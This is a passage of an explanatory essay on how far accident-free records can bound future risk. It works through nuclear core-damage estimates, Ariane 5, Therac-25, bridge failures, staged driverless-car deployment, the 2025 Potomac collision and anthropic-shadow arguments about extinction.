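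*Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents* (Minarick and Kukielka, 1982) presented the programme's first results. It identified 169 precursors at US plants from 1969 to 1979 and estimated that severe core damage would occur 1.7 to 4.5 times per 1,000 reactor-years. That was 34 to 90 times the core melt frequency in the commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study, which was about 1 in 20,000 reactor-years.

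The estimate was probably too high for the years that followed. US power reactors have since run for more than 4,000 reactor-years without another core melt, although even the lower estimate implied about seven. Plants made many changes after Three Mile Island, so some of the difference may be due to real improvement. A forecast based on precursors can be better than one based on a clean record and still be wrong by a large factor.

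### When a few accidents do most of the harm

The argument so far has concerned how often serious failures happen, but their severity can also vary enormously. Mining Technology reports that average annual deaths per company at 50 leading mining companies fell from 6.0 in 2014 to 4.8 in 2018, then jumped to 8.7 in 2019. That January, a dam holding mining waste collapsed at Brumadinho in Brazil, leaving 259 people dead and 11 missing. If the companies' figures include all 270, the collapse killed more people than all their other accidents combined, and those other deaths averaged about 3.3 per company, fewer than in any earlier year the article gives.

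Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed when extreme events are common enough to dominate the total. In *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2017) measured the severity of accidents and incidents in the nuclear industry in dollars. The rate of accidents costing more than $20 million had fallen since the 1970s. After Three Mile Island, the median cost fell by a factor of about 3.5, but the tail became much heavier. Chernobyl and Fukushima together cost nearly five times as much as the other 173 events combined.

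They describe costs since Three Mile Island with a Pareto distribution. If m is the smallest cost it covers, then

chance that an accident costs more than x = (m/x)^α

They estimated α at 0.5 to 0.6. With α = 0.55, multiplying x by ten multiplies the chance by 10^(−0.55), or 0.28, so accidents ten times as expensive are only about 3.5 times as rare. If α were 2, they would be 100 times as rare, and the largest accidents would matter far less.

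When α is below 1, the average cost in this formula is infinite. Real costs are finite, but the average of a short record is still a very poor guide to future costs. The largest accident so far typically grows in proportion to n^(1/α), where n is the number of accidents. With α = 0.55, each doubling of the number of accidents multiplies the largest by about 3.5. An industry can have dozens of moderate accidents, make improvements after each one, and still incur most of its losses later.

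The exact value of α is uncertain because it depends heavily on a few large accidents whose costs are hard to estimate. But the basic pattern is clear without a fitted curve, since two events account for more than 80% of the recorded cost. Both happened after 1985, so an analysis of the industry's losses that year would have included neither.

### Core melts before and after Fukushima

Before the Fukushima accident, advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency had recommended a target of less than one case of severe core damage per 10,000 reactor-years for existing reactors, and less than one per 100,000 for new ones. By March 2011 the world's power reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years. Five cores had melted in major accidents (one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima), or one per 2,900 reactor-years.

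The same tsunami caused all three reactor failures at Fukushima, so it makes more sense to count them as one accident. That makes three accidents in total, or one per 4,800 reactor-years. If we assume accidents happen at a constant rate, we can calculate how surprising three would be under each prediction.

| Predicted frequency per reactor-year | Accidents expected by March 2011 | Chance of three or more |
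|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (target for existing reactors) | 1.45 | 18% |
| 1 in 20,000 (Reactor Safety Study) | 0.73 | 4% |
| 1 in 100,000 (target for new reactors) | 0.15 | about 1 in 2,200 |

The record is therefore compatible with the target for existing reactors, although the observed rate was about twice the target. It is much harder to reconcile with claims that the reactors then running were ten times safer. With only three accidents, the 95% confidence interval for the rate is wide, from about 1 in 23,000 to 1 in 1,650. The calculation also treats very different designs as interchangeable, although Chernobyl's reactor had weaknesses that most others lacked.

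Backup generators, like duplicate programs, add less safety than their separate failure rates suggest if one cause can disable them all. The defences at the Fukushima plant assumed a tsunami of less than 6 metres. The one that reached the plant was about 14 metres high, and the water disabled nearly all the backup generators at once. An estimate based on how often single generators failed to start would have missed that danger, even with years of data.

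A flood at the Blayais nuclear plant in France was a much closer precursor to the Fukushima accident. In December 1999, a storm sent water over the plant's sea wall and flooded pumps needed to cool the reactors in an emergency. Fukushima's owner, TEPCO, also calculated in 2008 that a tsunami at its site could reach 15.7 metres. It asked for further study and had not raised the plant's defences when the tsunami arrived three years later.

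## Whether a record still counts after the system, its use or its scale changes

Fukushima's reactors ran at the same site for decades before the tsunami, but most technologies change sooner than that. Engineers update them, customers take them to new places, and successful companies sell more of them. Somebody then has to decide how much of the earlier safety record still applies, and engineers have made some serious mistakes by assuming that all of it did.

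### New flight conditions: Ariane 5

Europe's Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight, on 4 June 1996. The official inquiry report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), traces the loss to software that engineers had reused almost unchanged from Ariane 4.

The software ran in the unit that measures the rocket's movements. One function aligned the unit's sensors before launch and served no purpose after lift-off. It kept running for the first 40 seconds of flight because earlier Ariane rockets needed it to restart an interrupted countdown quickly, which launch crews had done once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and did not need the function. Lions presumes that engineers kept it because they thought it unwise to change software that worked well on Ariane 4.

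The function calculated a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed and converted it to a 16-bit format, which cannot hold anything above 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4, so the number exceeded that limit. The unit treated the error as a hardware failure and shut down. Its backup, which ran identical software, had shut down a fraction of a second earlier for the same reason. The main computer then read the failed unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go, which turned the rocket so sharply that the air tore it apart.

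Engineers had looked for this kind of error and found seven variables that could cause it. They protected four and left three unprotected to limit the computer's workload, because they believed that those three, including the one that failed, were physically limited or well within range. This was true for Ariane 4, as the inquiry's findings, quoted by Eachus in a newsgroup post, state that the number could not get near the limit during the first 40 seconds of flight. But the companies involved had agreed to omit Ariane 5's trajectory from the unit's specification, so nobody tested the unit on it. Lions concludes that a ground test with simulated flight data would have exposed the fault. ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* calls for complete simulations before any mission.

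Ariane 4 never flew Ariane 5's trajectory, so even a thousand more clean flights would not have shown whether the control system was safe on it. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, put the chance that the original control system would destroy the rocket on the new trajectory at 100%.

More often, the old record includes the new condition but has few cases of it. Suppose the bakery's van has made 3,000 trips without a serious crash, 30 of them on ice. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the risk of a serious crash is 0.1% for an average trip but 10% for a trip on ice. If the bakery moves to a mountain town where half the trips are icy, the bound for an average trip rises from 0.1% to about 5%.

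The bakery can make this calculation only if someone recorded which trips were icy. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* describes driverless-car logs in which each decision is labelled with the software version and driving conditions, so that an assessor can count only the part of the record that matches the case being assessed. Without such labels, a software record from one setting is hard to apply to another. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 that the same operating system could be far more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to measure the difference between sites well enough to use one site's record to predict reliability at the other.

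### Missing safeguards: Therac-25

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited made the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine for treating cancer. The company's earlier machines, the Therac-6 and Therac-20, had separate circuits and mechanical interlocks that stopped the beam if the settings were unsafe. The company reused some of the earlier machines' software in the Therac-25, but left out many of the interlocks and relied on the software instead. Between June 1985 and January 1987, Therac-25 machines gave six patients massive overdoses. At least three died of their injuries.

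"An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents" (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes a software fault in a radiation therapy machine. If an operator selected X-rays by mistake and changed the entry to electrons within about eight seconds, the software could miss part of the correction and leave the machine with a dangerous mixture of settings. Only a practised operator could type that fast, and a clinic in Tyler, Texas, treated more than 500 patients over two years before the fault injured anyone there.

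The Therac-20 had the same fault. After the accidents, a physicist at the University of Chicago found that students' unusual typing triggered it on his machine. The interlocks stopped the beam, and the only result was a blown fuse.

The Therac-20's clean record therefore belonged to the software and the interlocks together. Write e for the chance of a dangerous software error in one treatment, and m for the chance that the interlocks miss it. Then

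chance of an overdose = e × m

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a machine gives 10,000 treatments without an overdose and that its interlocks miss one dangerous error in 1,000. The upper bound on the overdose rate (e × m) is 3 in 10,000, so the upper bound on the software's rate of dangerous errors (e) is 3 in 10. The overdose record is therefore consistent with software that makes a dangerous error in almost a third of treatments. A count of blown fuses would have been much better evidence about what would happen without the interlocks.

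The manufacturer's 1983 safety analysis excluded programming errors, partly on the grounds that use on earlier machines had already reduced them. It put the chance that the computer would select the wrong mode at 4 in a billion. Leveson and Turner found no justification for that number.

### Small steps: suspension bridges

Ariane 5 and the Therac-25 both involved a definite change that somebody could have examined. When engineers instead extend a design a little at a time, each version closely resembles one that already works, and there may be no obvious point at which the record stops applying.

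The Tacoma Narrows suspension bridge in Washington State opened in July 1940. Four months later, a wind of about 42 miles an hour twisted it until it collapsed. Suspension bridges had become longer and more slender over the previous decades, and designers had come to think that they needed less and less stiffening. Designers calculated the wind's steady force but did not consider that wind could make a deck oscillate more and more. Tacoma Narrows was much shorter than the Golden Gate Bridge, which had opened three years earlier, but it was far more flexible and much more slender. Its span was 72 times its width and 350 times the depth of its deck, compared with 47 and 168 times for the Golden Gate.

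In *Structural Accidents and Their Causes* (1977), the engineers Paul Sibly and Alastair Walker found a common pattern in several famous bridge failures, which occurred about 30 years apart. The first bridges of a new type worked well, so later designers made them longer or lighter. An effect that had been too small to matter in the early bridges then grew until it caused a collapse.

| Year | Bridge | Type | Years since previous failure |
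|---|---|---|---|
| 1847 | Dee, England | Cast-iron girder | |
| 1879 | Tay, Scotland | Iron truss | 32 |
| 1907 | Quebec, Canada | Steel cantilever | 28 |
| 1940 | Tacoma Narrows, United States | Suspension | 33 |
| 1970 | Milford Haven, Wales, and West Gate, Australia | Steel box girder | 30 |

Successful bridges could mislead the designer of a longer one, because some effects grow much faster than the span. The sag of a simple beam under an even load, for example, grows with the fourth power of its span if nothing else changes. If an effect that grows this fast uses up 1% of a bridge's safety margin, doubling the span raises that to 16%, which a designer could still ignore. At 3.2 times the original span, the effect uses up 105% of the margin and the bridge fails.

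Henry Petroski, an American engineer who wrote about failure, popularised the pattern in the 1990s. He suggested that 30 years is roughly one professional generation, after which young engineers can calculate a design but no longer know why its inventors were cautious. He used the pattern to predict another major failure around 2000, perhaps of a cable-stayed bridge.

The regular spacing may reflect which failures were counted. The table omits the bridge at Ashtabula, Ohio, which collapsed under a train in 1876; a second fatal collapse at Quebec in 1916; and the Silver Bridge between Ohio and West Virginia, which fell in 1967 and killed 46 people. If five failures happened at random over those 123 years, with one at each end, the chance that every gap would be at least 28 years is (1 − 4 × 28/123)³, or about 1 in 1,400, but that calculation assumes that nobody chose which five failures to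 count.

If 30 serious bridge failures happened at random between 1845 and 1975, there would be 142,506 ways to pick five of them. On average, about two of those sets would have consecutive failures that were all 28 to 33 years apart. With 20 failures, the average is only 0.25, so the chance of finding such a pattern depends on how many failures are on the list. Sibly and Walker had an engineering reason for choosing their five, since each involved a type of bridge that designers had extended beyond its safe limits. Even so, four gaps are too few to establish a cycle when the list could have been drawn up differently.

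A better test of the 30-year cycle is whether it predicted anything. London's Millennium Bridge opened in June 2000, swayed under its first crowds and closed two days later for almost two years. Petroski counted this as a success for his forecast of a major failure. The designers had overlooked an effect, but this was a footbridge of an unusual suspension type, nobody was hurt, and it did not collapse. If swaying counts as a major failure, a forecaster could probably find one near any date. The engineering of each case supports the pattern of overextended designs well, but the 30-year cycle could easily be a coincidence. An engineer deciding whether to trust a new bridge should therefore consider how far its design goes beyond existing bridges, not the time since the last collapse.

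### More copies: Adams's faults

When more copies of the same program are sold, faults that are very rare in any one copy can become routine across all of them. The once-in-5,000-years faults that Littlewood and Strigini describe come from a 1984 study of large software systems by Edward Adams of IBM.

A customer who runs one copy continuously for 30 years has a 0.6% chance of seeing any particular fault of this kind. If 10,000 customers each run a copy, they accumulate 10,000 years of execution every year, so

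expected appearances per year = 10,000/5,000 = 2

With a hundred such faults, a single customer would have a failure about once in 50 years, while the manufacturer would hear of 200 a year. Nearly every customer could truthfully report no failures that year, even though a copy was failing about every two days. As with the bakery's fleet of vans, the added risk falls on whoever is responsible for all the copies.

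Bishop (2013), in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, considers an aircraft system that testing has shown to fail dangerously no more than once in 10,000 hours. With 100 such systems on every airliner and 50 million flying hours a year, that limit would allow 500,000 fatal accidents annually. The actual number at the time was about 40, from all causes, so the systems must have been far better than testing alone could show.

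Bishop also explains why failures need not keep increasing as more copies are deployed. If engineers ground the fleet after each failure and have a chance f of finding and fixing the fault, the fault causes 1/f failures on average before they remove it, however large the fleet becomes. In his example, f is 10% and one dangerous failure in 1,000 causes an accident, so a single fault causes an average of ten failures and 0.01 accidents over the fleet's lifetime. If the aircraft keep flying and each repair takes three months, the number of accidents roughly doubles.

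This reasoning assumes that repairs do not introduce new faults. Littlewood and Strigini cite evidence from Adams's study that, in some large systems, fixes eventually became as likely to worsen the software as to improve it. Bishop's limit is an average over the fleet's life, and he acknowledges that the earliest users could face a higher risk than later ones.

### Widening use in stages

Early use can quickly expose a system that is much worse than its designers think. In workshop slides, Strigini (2025) imagines that 90% of newly certified airliner models have at most a 1 in 10 million chance of an accident per flight, but the other 10% have a 1 in 100 chance. A passenger on a new model would face a risk of about 1 in 1,000, almost all of it because the certifiers might be wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, cite the Boeing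 737 MAX and Fukushima as real cases in which safety assessments were badly wrong.

On Strigini's figures, 500 clean flights would cut the passenger's risk to about 1 in 135,000, and 1,000 would cut it to about 1 in 7 million, because very few of the bad models would fly that long without a crash. The reduction depends on how often the bad models crash. If they crashed only once in 100,000 flights, nearly all of them would also complete 1,000 flights safely, and the record would hardly change the risk.

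Rushby and colleagues use similar reasoning in their account of airliner certification. Let p be the certifier's confidence that the software has no dangerous faults, and q the chance that faulty software fails on any one flight. Then

chance of n clean flights = p + (1 − p)(1 − q)^n

The second part shrinks as n grows, but the first does not. A certifier who is 90% sure that the software has no dangerous faults can therefore expect at least a 90% chance of a clean lifetime, however many flights that involves. Test flights add some protection in case the software does have a fault. Under conservative Bayesian inference, which takes the least favourable value of q, 1,000 clean test flights raise the chance that the next 9,000 will be clean to at least 93%. Ten aircraft making five flights a day would complete those 9,000 in about six months. If they have no failures, the 10,000 clean flights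 then support the same 93% forecast for another 90,000, which 100 aircraft would complete in six months at the same rate.

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini's 2022 paper turns this reasoning into a rule for deciding how fast to expand. The company sets the probability it requires that a stage will be accident-free, and states how confident it is that the system has no dangerous faults. The worst-case forecast then depends only on the ratio of planned operation to accident-free operation so far.

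| Planned operation, as a multiple of the clean record | Initial confidence needed for a 90% chance of no accident | For 95% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 82% | 96% |
| 3 | 80% | 90% | 98% |
| 5 | 84% | 92% | 98% |
| 10 | 86% | 93% | 99% |
| 100 | 89% | 95% | 99% |

In the bottom row, the company needs almost as much confidence before it starts as it wants at the end, so the record adds very little.

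Bishop and colleagues apply the rule to a trial of driverless cars. The company is 80% confident in the cars and requires a 90% chance of no accident at each stage, so it may plan up to three times as much driving as it has completed. One car drives for a month without an accident, which supports another three car-months. In the first stage, the company runs three cars for a month. If they have no accident, the record is four car-months and supports another 12. In the second stage, the company uses nine of those 12 by running nine cars for a month. If they have no accident either, the record is 13 car-months and supports running the nine cars for another 4.3 months.

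The 90% requirement applies to each stage separately. After the first car's accident-free month, the chance that both expansion stages will be accident-free could be as low as 84.5%. The company could therefore be accepting a 15.5% risk of an accident over the two stages while keeping to a 10% limit in each. It also starts the first month with no driving record, relying only on its initial confidence.

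A clean record also covers a shorter period when the fleet is growing. If a factory adds cars at a steady rate, the total distance they have driven grows with the square of time. A record that supports five times as much driving as the fleet has already done allows the total to grow sixfold, which takes √6, or about 2.45, times as long. A clean first year then covers about another 17 months, whereas it would cover five more years if the fleet stayed the same size.

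Suppose a company runs five vehicles on a controlled site, such as a mine, for two years without an accident. If it then adds ten vehicles a month, the record covers only about the next ten months. If it instead adds three a month for the first year, the record covers at least the next 15 months throughout that year.

These forecasts are valid only under several conditions.

- Neither the vehicles nor the way people use them changes. A company that tests only in summer cannot use the results to forecast winter driving, and one test car cannot sample every region where the fleet will operate.
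- Accidents on different trips are roughly independent of each other.
- The initial confidence has good evidence behind it. For cars that rely on machine learning, Bishop and colleagues do not expect anyone to be confident that there are no dangerous faults. They substitute a belief that such faults cause at most one accident per 100 million kilometres, which works for a short trial but not for the lifetime of a large fleet.
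- There have been no accidents. A single one would destroy the method's confidence in future operation, so it cannot be used for a fleet so large that even good cars will sometimes crash.

Frequent software updates break the first condition. A company can keep counting the old record if it can show convincingly that an update did not make the car less safe. AI companies face the same problem when they replace one model with the next.

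### Reusing a record after a change

Regulators often ask whether something new is no worse than what it replaces, as in the US Food and Drug Administration's "substantial equivalence" test for medical devices. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues point out that such rules do not specify how much of the old record should count when the answer is uncertain. In August 2026, they published a framework intended to calculate this.

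In the winter-to-summer example, the assessor wants to know whether a driverless car fails in no more than 1 in 1,000 summer driving scenarios. The assessor is 80% confident that the chance of failure in winter is at most 1 in 10,000, and equally confident that this holds in summer. The assessor is also 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter, because hazardous conditions make up 14% of winter scenarios and 9% of summer ones.

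After 200 clean summer scenarios, the published confidence that the car meets the limit is 0.844. Adding 1,000 clean winter scenarios raises it only to about 0.899. More winter driving would add little, because the assessor would still be unsure whether winter resembles summer. The result assumes that the software stays the same, that nobody has missed a failure in either season, and that the assessor's three beliefs are sound.

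Even these modest figures seem too high. The published paper omits the proof, but a minimum level of confidence has to hold for every set of beliefs that fits the assessor's three statements, including the following one.

| Share of belief | Chance of failure in a winter scenario | Chance of failure in a summer scenario |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | Zero | Just over 1 in 1,000 |
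| 10% | Just over 1 in 1,000 | Just over 1 in 1,000 |
| 10% | Certain | 1 in 10,000 |

Multiplying each share by the chance of a clean record gives a confidence of 0.827 after the 200 summer scenarios and 0.847 after adding the winter ones. The old record loses most of its value, since 1,000 winter scenarios are worth about 160 summer ones by this calculation and about 120 by the published figure.

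A clean winter is weak evidence of safety in summer largely because of the possibility in the table's second row, a car that never fails in winter but is too dangerous in summer. A long clean winter makes that possibility more likely relative to the others, because such a car would be certain to have one. Ariane 4's software was in the same position. It was safe on every trajectory that Ariane 4 flew, and each successful flight gave engineers another reason to leave it unchanged.

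## Whether a record leaves failures out

Engineers could at least trust their count of Ariane 4 failures, because nobody could have overlooked a rocket breaking up in flight, but many failures are easier to miss. A record can look clean because nobody noticed the failures, because people noticed them and kept quiet, or because nobody was left to report them.

### Failures that nobody counts

Suppose the bakery has sold 10,000 loaves and no customer has reported a serious allergic reaction. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the risk is 3 in 10,000 per loaf. But some customers who fall ill will blame something else they ate. Write p for the chance that a loaf causes a reaction and d for the fraction of reactions that the bakery hears about. Each loaf then has a chance dp of leading to a report, and the upper bound solves

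(1 − dp)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/(dn)

If the bakery hears about one reaction in five, d is 0.2 and the upper bound is five times higher, at 15 in 10,000. If it hears about one in 100, the bound is 3%, the same as for 100 loaves with perfect reporting.

The formula needs an estimate of d, which we can rarely get from the record alone. Comparing two separate reporting systems can help. Suppose pilots report 20 close calls, controllers report 10, and five events appear in both sets of reports. The pilots reported five of the controllers' ten, so their d is about one half and the true total is about 40. This works only if the two groups miss events independently. If darkness hides the same close calls from both, 40 is too low.

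A complete absence of reports can be evidence of a low d. If a unit that reports its hazards properly would file ten reports a year on average, its chance of filing none in a year is e^(−10), or about 1 in 22,000. A year without reports is much more likely to mean that the unit isn't reporting its hazards than that it is safe.

### The Washington collision

On 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and an American Airlines flight collided over the Potomac River, half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 67 people on board died. US airlines had gone almost 16 years without a major crash, since a Colgan Air flight came down near Buffalo in February 2009. The NTSB press release *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) calls the collision the country's deadliest aviation accident since November 2001.

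*Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the final report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), blames the layout of the airspace first. The helicopter was following a charted route down the river with a maximum height of 200 feet. A helicopter at that height over the east bank would have had only about 75 feet of vertical clearance from a plane descending normally to runway 33, and less if it strayed further over the water. The Army had not made sure its pilots knew how much error their altimeters were allowed. The crew was flying above the limit, and the aircraft collided at about 278 feet.

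Controllers relied heavily on visual separation, in which a pilot reports seeing another aircraft and takes responsibility for avoiding it. The helicopter's instructor pilot reported seeing the traffic without positively identifying the plane. Poor radio reception had caused the crew to miss the message that the plane was circling to a different runway. One controller was handling both planes and helicopters. The plane's collision-avoidance system alerted its pilots to nearby traffic but didn't tell them to climb or descend, because it is designed not to do so near the ground. The pilots noticed the helicopter about one second before impact.

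Investigators then searched the records for earlier close approaches. Between October 2021 and December 2024, commercial planes made 944,179 flights to or from the airport. On 15,214 occasions, a plane and a helicopter came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other. On 85 of those occasions, they came within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically.

How common close calls seemed to be depended on which source someone consulted.

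| Source | Period | Events per year near the airport |
|---|---|---|
| Army near-miss reports | 2019–25 | 0 |
| Public database of near midair collisions | 1987–2021 | 0.9 |
| Controllers' voluntary reports | 2011–23 | 2.1 |
| Controllers' mandatory reports | 2013–24 | 8.2 |
| Airline pilots' voluntary reports | 2020–24 | 17.9 |
| Radar: within 500 feet, on two helicopter routes | 2018–25 | 67 |
| Radar: within one nautical mile and 400 feet | 2021–24 | 4,681 |

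The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) counts an approach within 500 feet as a near midair collision. If every pilot's report described one of the 67 such encounters a year, pilots reported about 27% of them. That figure is rough, and the NTSB points out that pilots who could see each other and kept apart had no reason to file a report. The radar average also seems to leave out some months, because 348 encounters at 5.6 a month would take 62 months, but the stated period lasts 86.

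Some of the evidence was missing. The Army did not collect flight data from its helicopters to monitor safety, so it did not know how often they flew too high. A later analysis of 523 flights along the relevant stretch of the route found that about half exceeded the height limit at some point. Pilots in the brigade involved had filed no hazard reports in the year before the accident. About half the commercial planes using the airport did not record traffic alerts for later analysis.

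The collision-avoidance data were incomplete and made Washington look safer than average. Planes near Washington received 13.9 instructions to climb or descend per 10,000 flights, compared with 21.7 nationally, and the airport ranked 114th of 257. But the system does not issue these instructions close to the ground, where planes crossed the helicopter route.

The FAA had the radar data but used them mainly to study how efficiently traffic flowed. One of its programs automatically flagged 874 risky encounters around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. Reviewers, who were mostly checking for rule violations, classified none of them as a near midair collision. After a military helicopter nearly hit a regional jet in the same area in 2013, a group of tower controllers proposed moving or removing the route. They later suggested marking danger spots on the helicopter chart, but the FAA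 rejected the idea because its charts used "hotspots" only for movements on the ground.

A forecaster should treat missing data and unexamined data differently. If data are missing, the forecaster can widen the upper bound by 1/d and ask for better instruments. If data exist but nobody has examined them, widening the bound is the wrong remedy because the record may not be clean. The same data can be unavailable to one organization and unexamined at another. PSA, the regional airline that operated the flight, reviewed its own pilots' reports and found no raised risk of hitting a helicopter, but it had no access to the FAA's radar analysis.

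Even the radar counts could not show how likely a collision was. The 39 months without a collision give an upper bound of almost one collision a year, and, as with the bakery's red lights, counting 15,214 close approaches does not change that bound. The NTSB also notes that there was no standard measure for comparing close approaches at different airports, so it is hard to tell how unusual Washington was. The 75 feet of clearance, which anyone could have calculated from the charts, and the controllers' objections were better warnings, and neither depended on hindsight.

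### Catastrophes that leave no observers

Investigators could reconstruct Washington's near misses because people and computers survived them. No one could investigate a catastrophe that killed everybody, so anyone who looks back at history will find that none has happened, however often such catastrophes occur.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that this makes people underestimate the danger. They write P for the chance of a catastrophe, such as the eruption of a supervolcano, in some past period, and Q for the chance that humanity survives it. Among those who are still alive afterwards,

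chance of finding a catastrophe in the past = PQ/(1 − P + PQ)

In the example given by Ćirković and colleagues, a supervolcano has a 50% chance of erupting (P), and people have a 10% chance of surviving an eruption (Q). Out of 1,000 planets like Earth, 500 would have an eruption and people would survive on 50 of those, so 550 planets would still have people. Only 50 of the 550, or one in 11, would have an eruption in their past. The true chance of an eruption is therefore 5.5 times the rate that survivors would find in their planets' histories. As Q falls towards zero, this ratio grows without limit, and Ćirković and colleagues conclude that history gives no grounds for confidence about events that would certainly kill everyone. They call the unobservable part of history the anthropic shadow.

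Ćirković and colleagues apply the argument to a debate about particle colliders. In 1983 the physicists Hut and Rees argued that colliders would not destroy the Earth, because cosmic rays had caused more energetic collisions for about 4.5 billion years without destroying it. Ćirković and colleagues do not count this long survival as evidence of safety, since nobody could have observed anything else. The bias matters less when evidence comes from elsewhere. For example, astronomers can count exploding stars in other galaxies, whether or not a nearby one would have killed us.

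Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the factor of 5.5 but denies that survivors should multiply their estimates by it. The calculation derives what survivors will see from a known P, whereas survivors are trying to estimate P from what they see.

Suppose people have survived n periods, k of which had an eruption. The chance of that history is

(number of ways to arrange k eruptions) × P^k(1 − P)^(n−k) × Q^k

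The last factor, the chance of surviving k eruptions, does not depend on P. It therefore lowers the probability of the history by the same proportion for every value of P, so the best-fitting value is k/n, as for a coin that landed heads k times in n throws.

To compare the two approaches, suppose Q is 10% and people find one eruption in 11 periods. They consider two possible values for P, one half and one in 11.

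| Evidence | Chance if P is 1/2 | Chance if P is 1/11 | What it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| People survive all 11 periods | 0.14% | 39% | 1/11, by 281 to 1 |
| Survivors find exactly one eruption | 39% | 9.9% | 1/2, by 3.9 to 1 |
| Both | 0.054% | 3.9% | 1/11, by 72 to 1 |

The second row shows the anthropic shadow. Thomas argues that Ćirković and colleagues left out the first row, in which survival is strong evidence that eruptions are rare.

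A defender of the anthropic shadow can reply that survivors cannot treat their survival as evidence, because they could not have observed their own extinction. Thomas answers with the example of Jill, a Martian who is in no danger from volcanoes on Earth. She could have watched humanity die out but saw it survive, so she can treat its survival as evidence. Jack, who lives on Earth, knows the same history. The only thing he knows that Jill doesn't is that he is Jack, and it is hard to see how that could be evidence about volcanoes.

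How much a record of survivors shows depends largely on how they were chosen. Thomas compares two studies of a Mediterranean diet. In one, a researcher seeks out ten centenarians and learns almost nothing from the fact that none has had a fatal heart attack. In the other, the researcher picks ten people at random when they are young and all of them reach 100, so the diet looks very good. People who believe in the anthropic shadow in effect treat humanity like the centenarians in the first study. Thomas thinks neither study matches our position exactly, so he relies on the Martian example.

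His answer also depends on an unsettled question about probability. Some philosophers imagine a person who does not yet know who they are, and ask how likely that person is to be Jack in a world with few people or with many. Because a catastrophe changes how many people ever live, this reasoning can also change the probability they assign to the catastrophe. Thomas replies that the same reasoning would make the probability of heads in an ordinary coin toss depend on how many people would exist after each result. His reply is a good reason to prefer his approach, but it does not settle the dispute.

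### Bounding the risk of extinction

Others have used humanity's survival as evidence of safety. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) use how long humans have existed to estimate how high the risk of extinction from all natural causes could be, including causes nobody has thought of. At a constant risk of 1 in 14,000 a year, humans would have had only about a one in a million chance of lasting 200,000 years.

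| Starting point | Years survived | Yearly risk that makes survival a one in ten chance | Yearly risk that makes survival a one in a million chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils in Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Older fossil in Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 22,800 |
| First members of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that the annual risk of human extinction from natural causes is almost guaranteed to be below 1 in 14,000 and likely to be below 1 in 87,000. Applying the rule of three to 200,000 years of human survival gives a bound of 3/200,000, or about 1 in 67,000. All these bounds assume that natural dangers are no greater now than they were for our ancestors.

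According to the anthropic shadow objection, a species may need a long time to develop science, so anyone able to date fossils would find a long history behind them, however dangerous the world was. To test this, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues added to their model a step at which humans become able to study their own past. They assumed in turn that this step comes by chance at a constant rate, by chance at a rising rate, after several smaller steps, or after a fixed time.

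With a constant rate, the bias stays small however slow the step is. The strictest bound rises by a factor of only 1.2, and the one-in-ten bound by less than 2. This is because the few species that develop science in a very dangerous world must do so quickly. Suppose extinction takes 1,000 years on average and science takes a million. The species that develop science before going extinct do so after about 1,000 years on average, so their scientists would find a history far shorter than ours.

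That protection disappears if science always takes a fixed time to develop. If that time is 195,000 years, everyone who can ask the question has survived at least that long, and only the remaining 5,000 years are informative. A rising rate or a long series of steps can have nearly the same effect. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think a fixed time is implausible because evolution and culture involve a lot of chance. Surviving a high risk for so long would also be very unlikely. With a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000, the chance of lasting 200,000 years is e^(−20), or about 1 in 500 million (they print 1 in 200 million).

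Thomas thinks they did not need to correct for bias. Their correction assumes that humans survived long enough to develop science, and counts only the remaining information as evidence. Thomas counts that survival as evidence too, and the uncorrected bound then returns under all four assumptions, including that of a fixed time. The two sides therefore disagree more about the method than about the answer. Natural extinction is unlikely in any given century, unless science needs a nearly fixed and very long time to develop.

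### The years without nuclear war

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say that no similar guarantee covers nuclear war, because our ancestors never faced it. Two rival powers have had nuclear weapons only since the Soviet Union's first test in August 1949. The 77 years since put an upper bound of 3/77, or 3.9%, on the annual chance of nuclear war. By the one-in-a-million standard used for natural extinction, the record excludes only rates above about 18% a year. If the true rate were 1% a year, the chance of 77 years without a nuclear war would be 46%.

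The 77 years without a nuclear war are a short record, which is a larger problem than the anthropic shadow. A nuclear war would probably leave survivors, who would know that it had happened. If the chance of a nuclear war since 1949 was 50%, and humanity had a 90% chance of surviving it, then by the formula of Ćirković and colleagues, survivors would find a nuclear war in their past 47% of the time. Their record would understate the chance of war by a factor of only 1.06. If humanity's chance of surviving were 50%, the factor would still be only 1.5.

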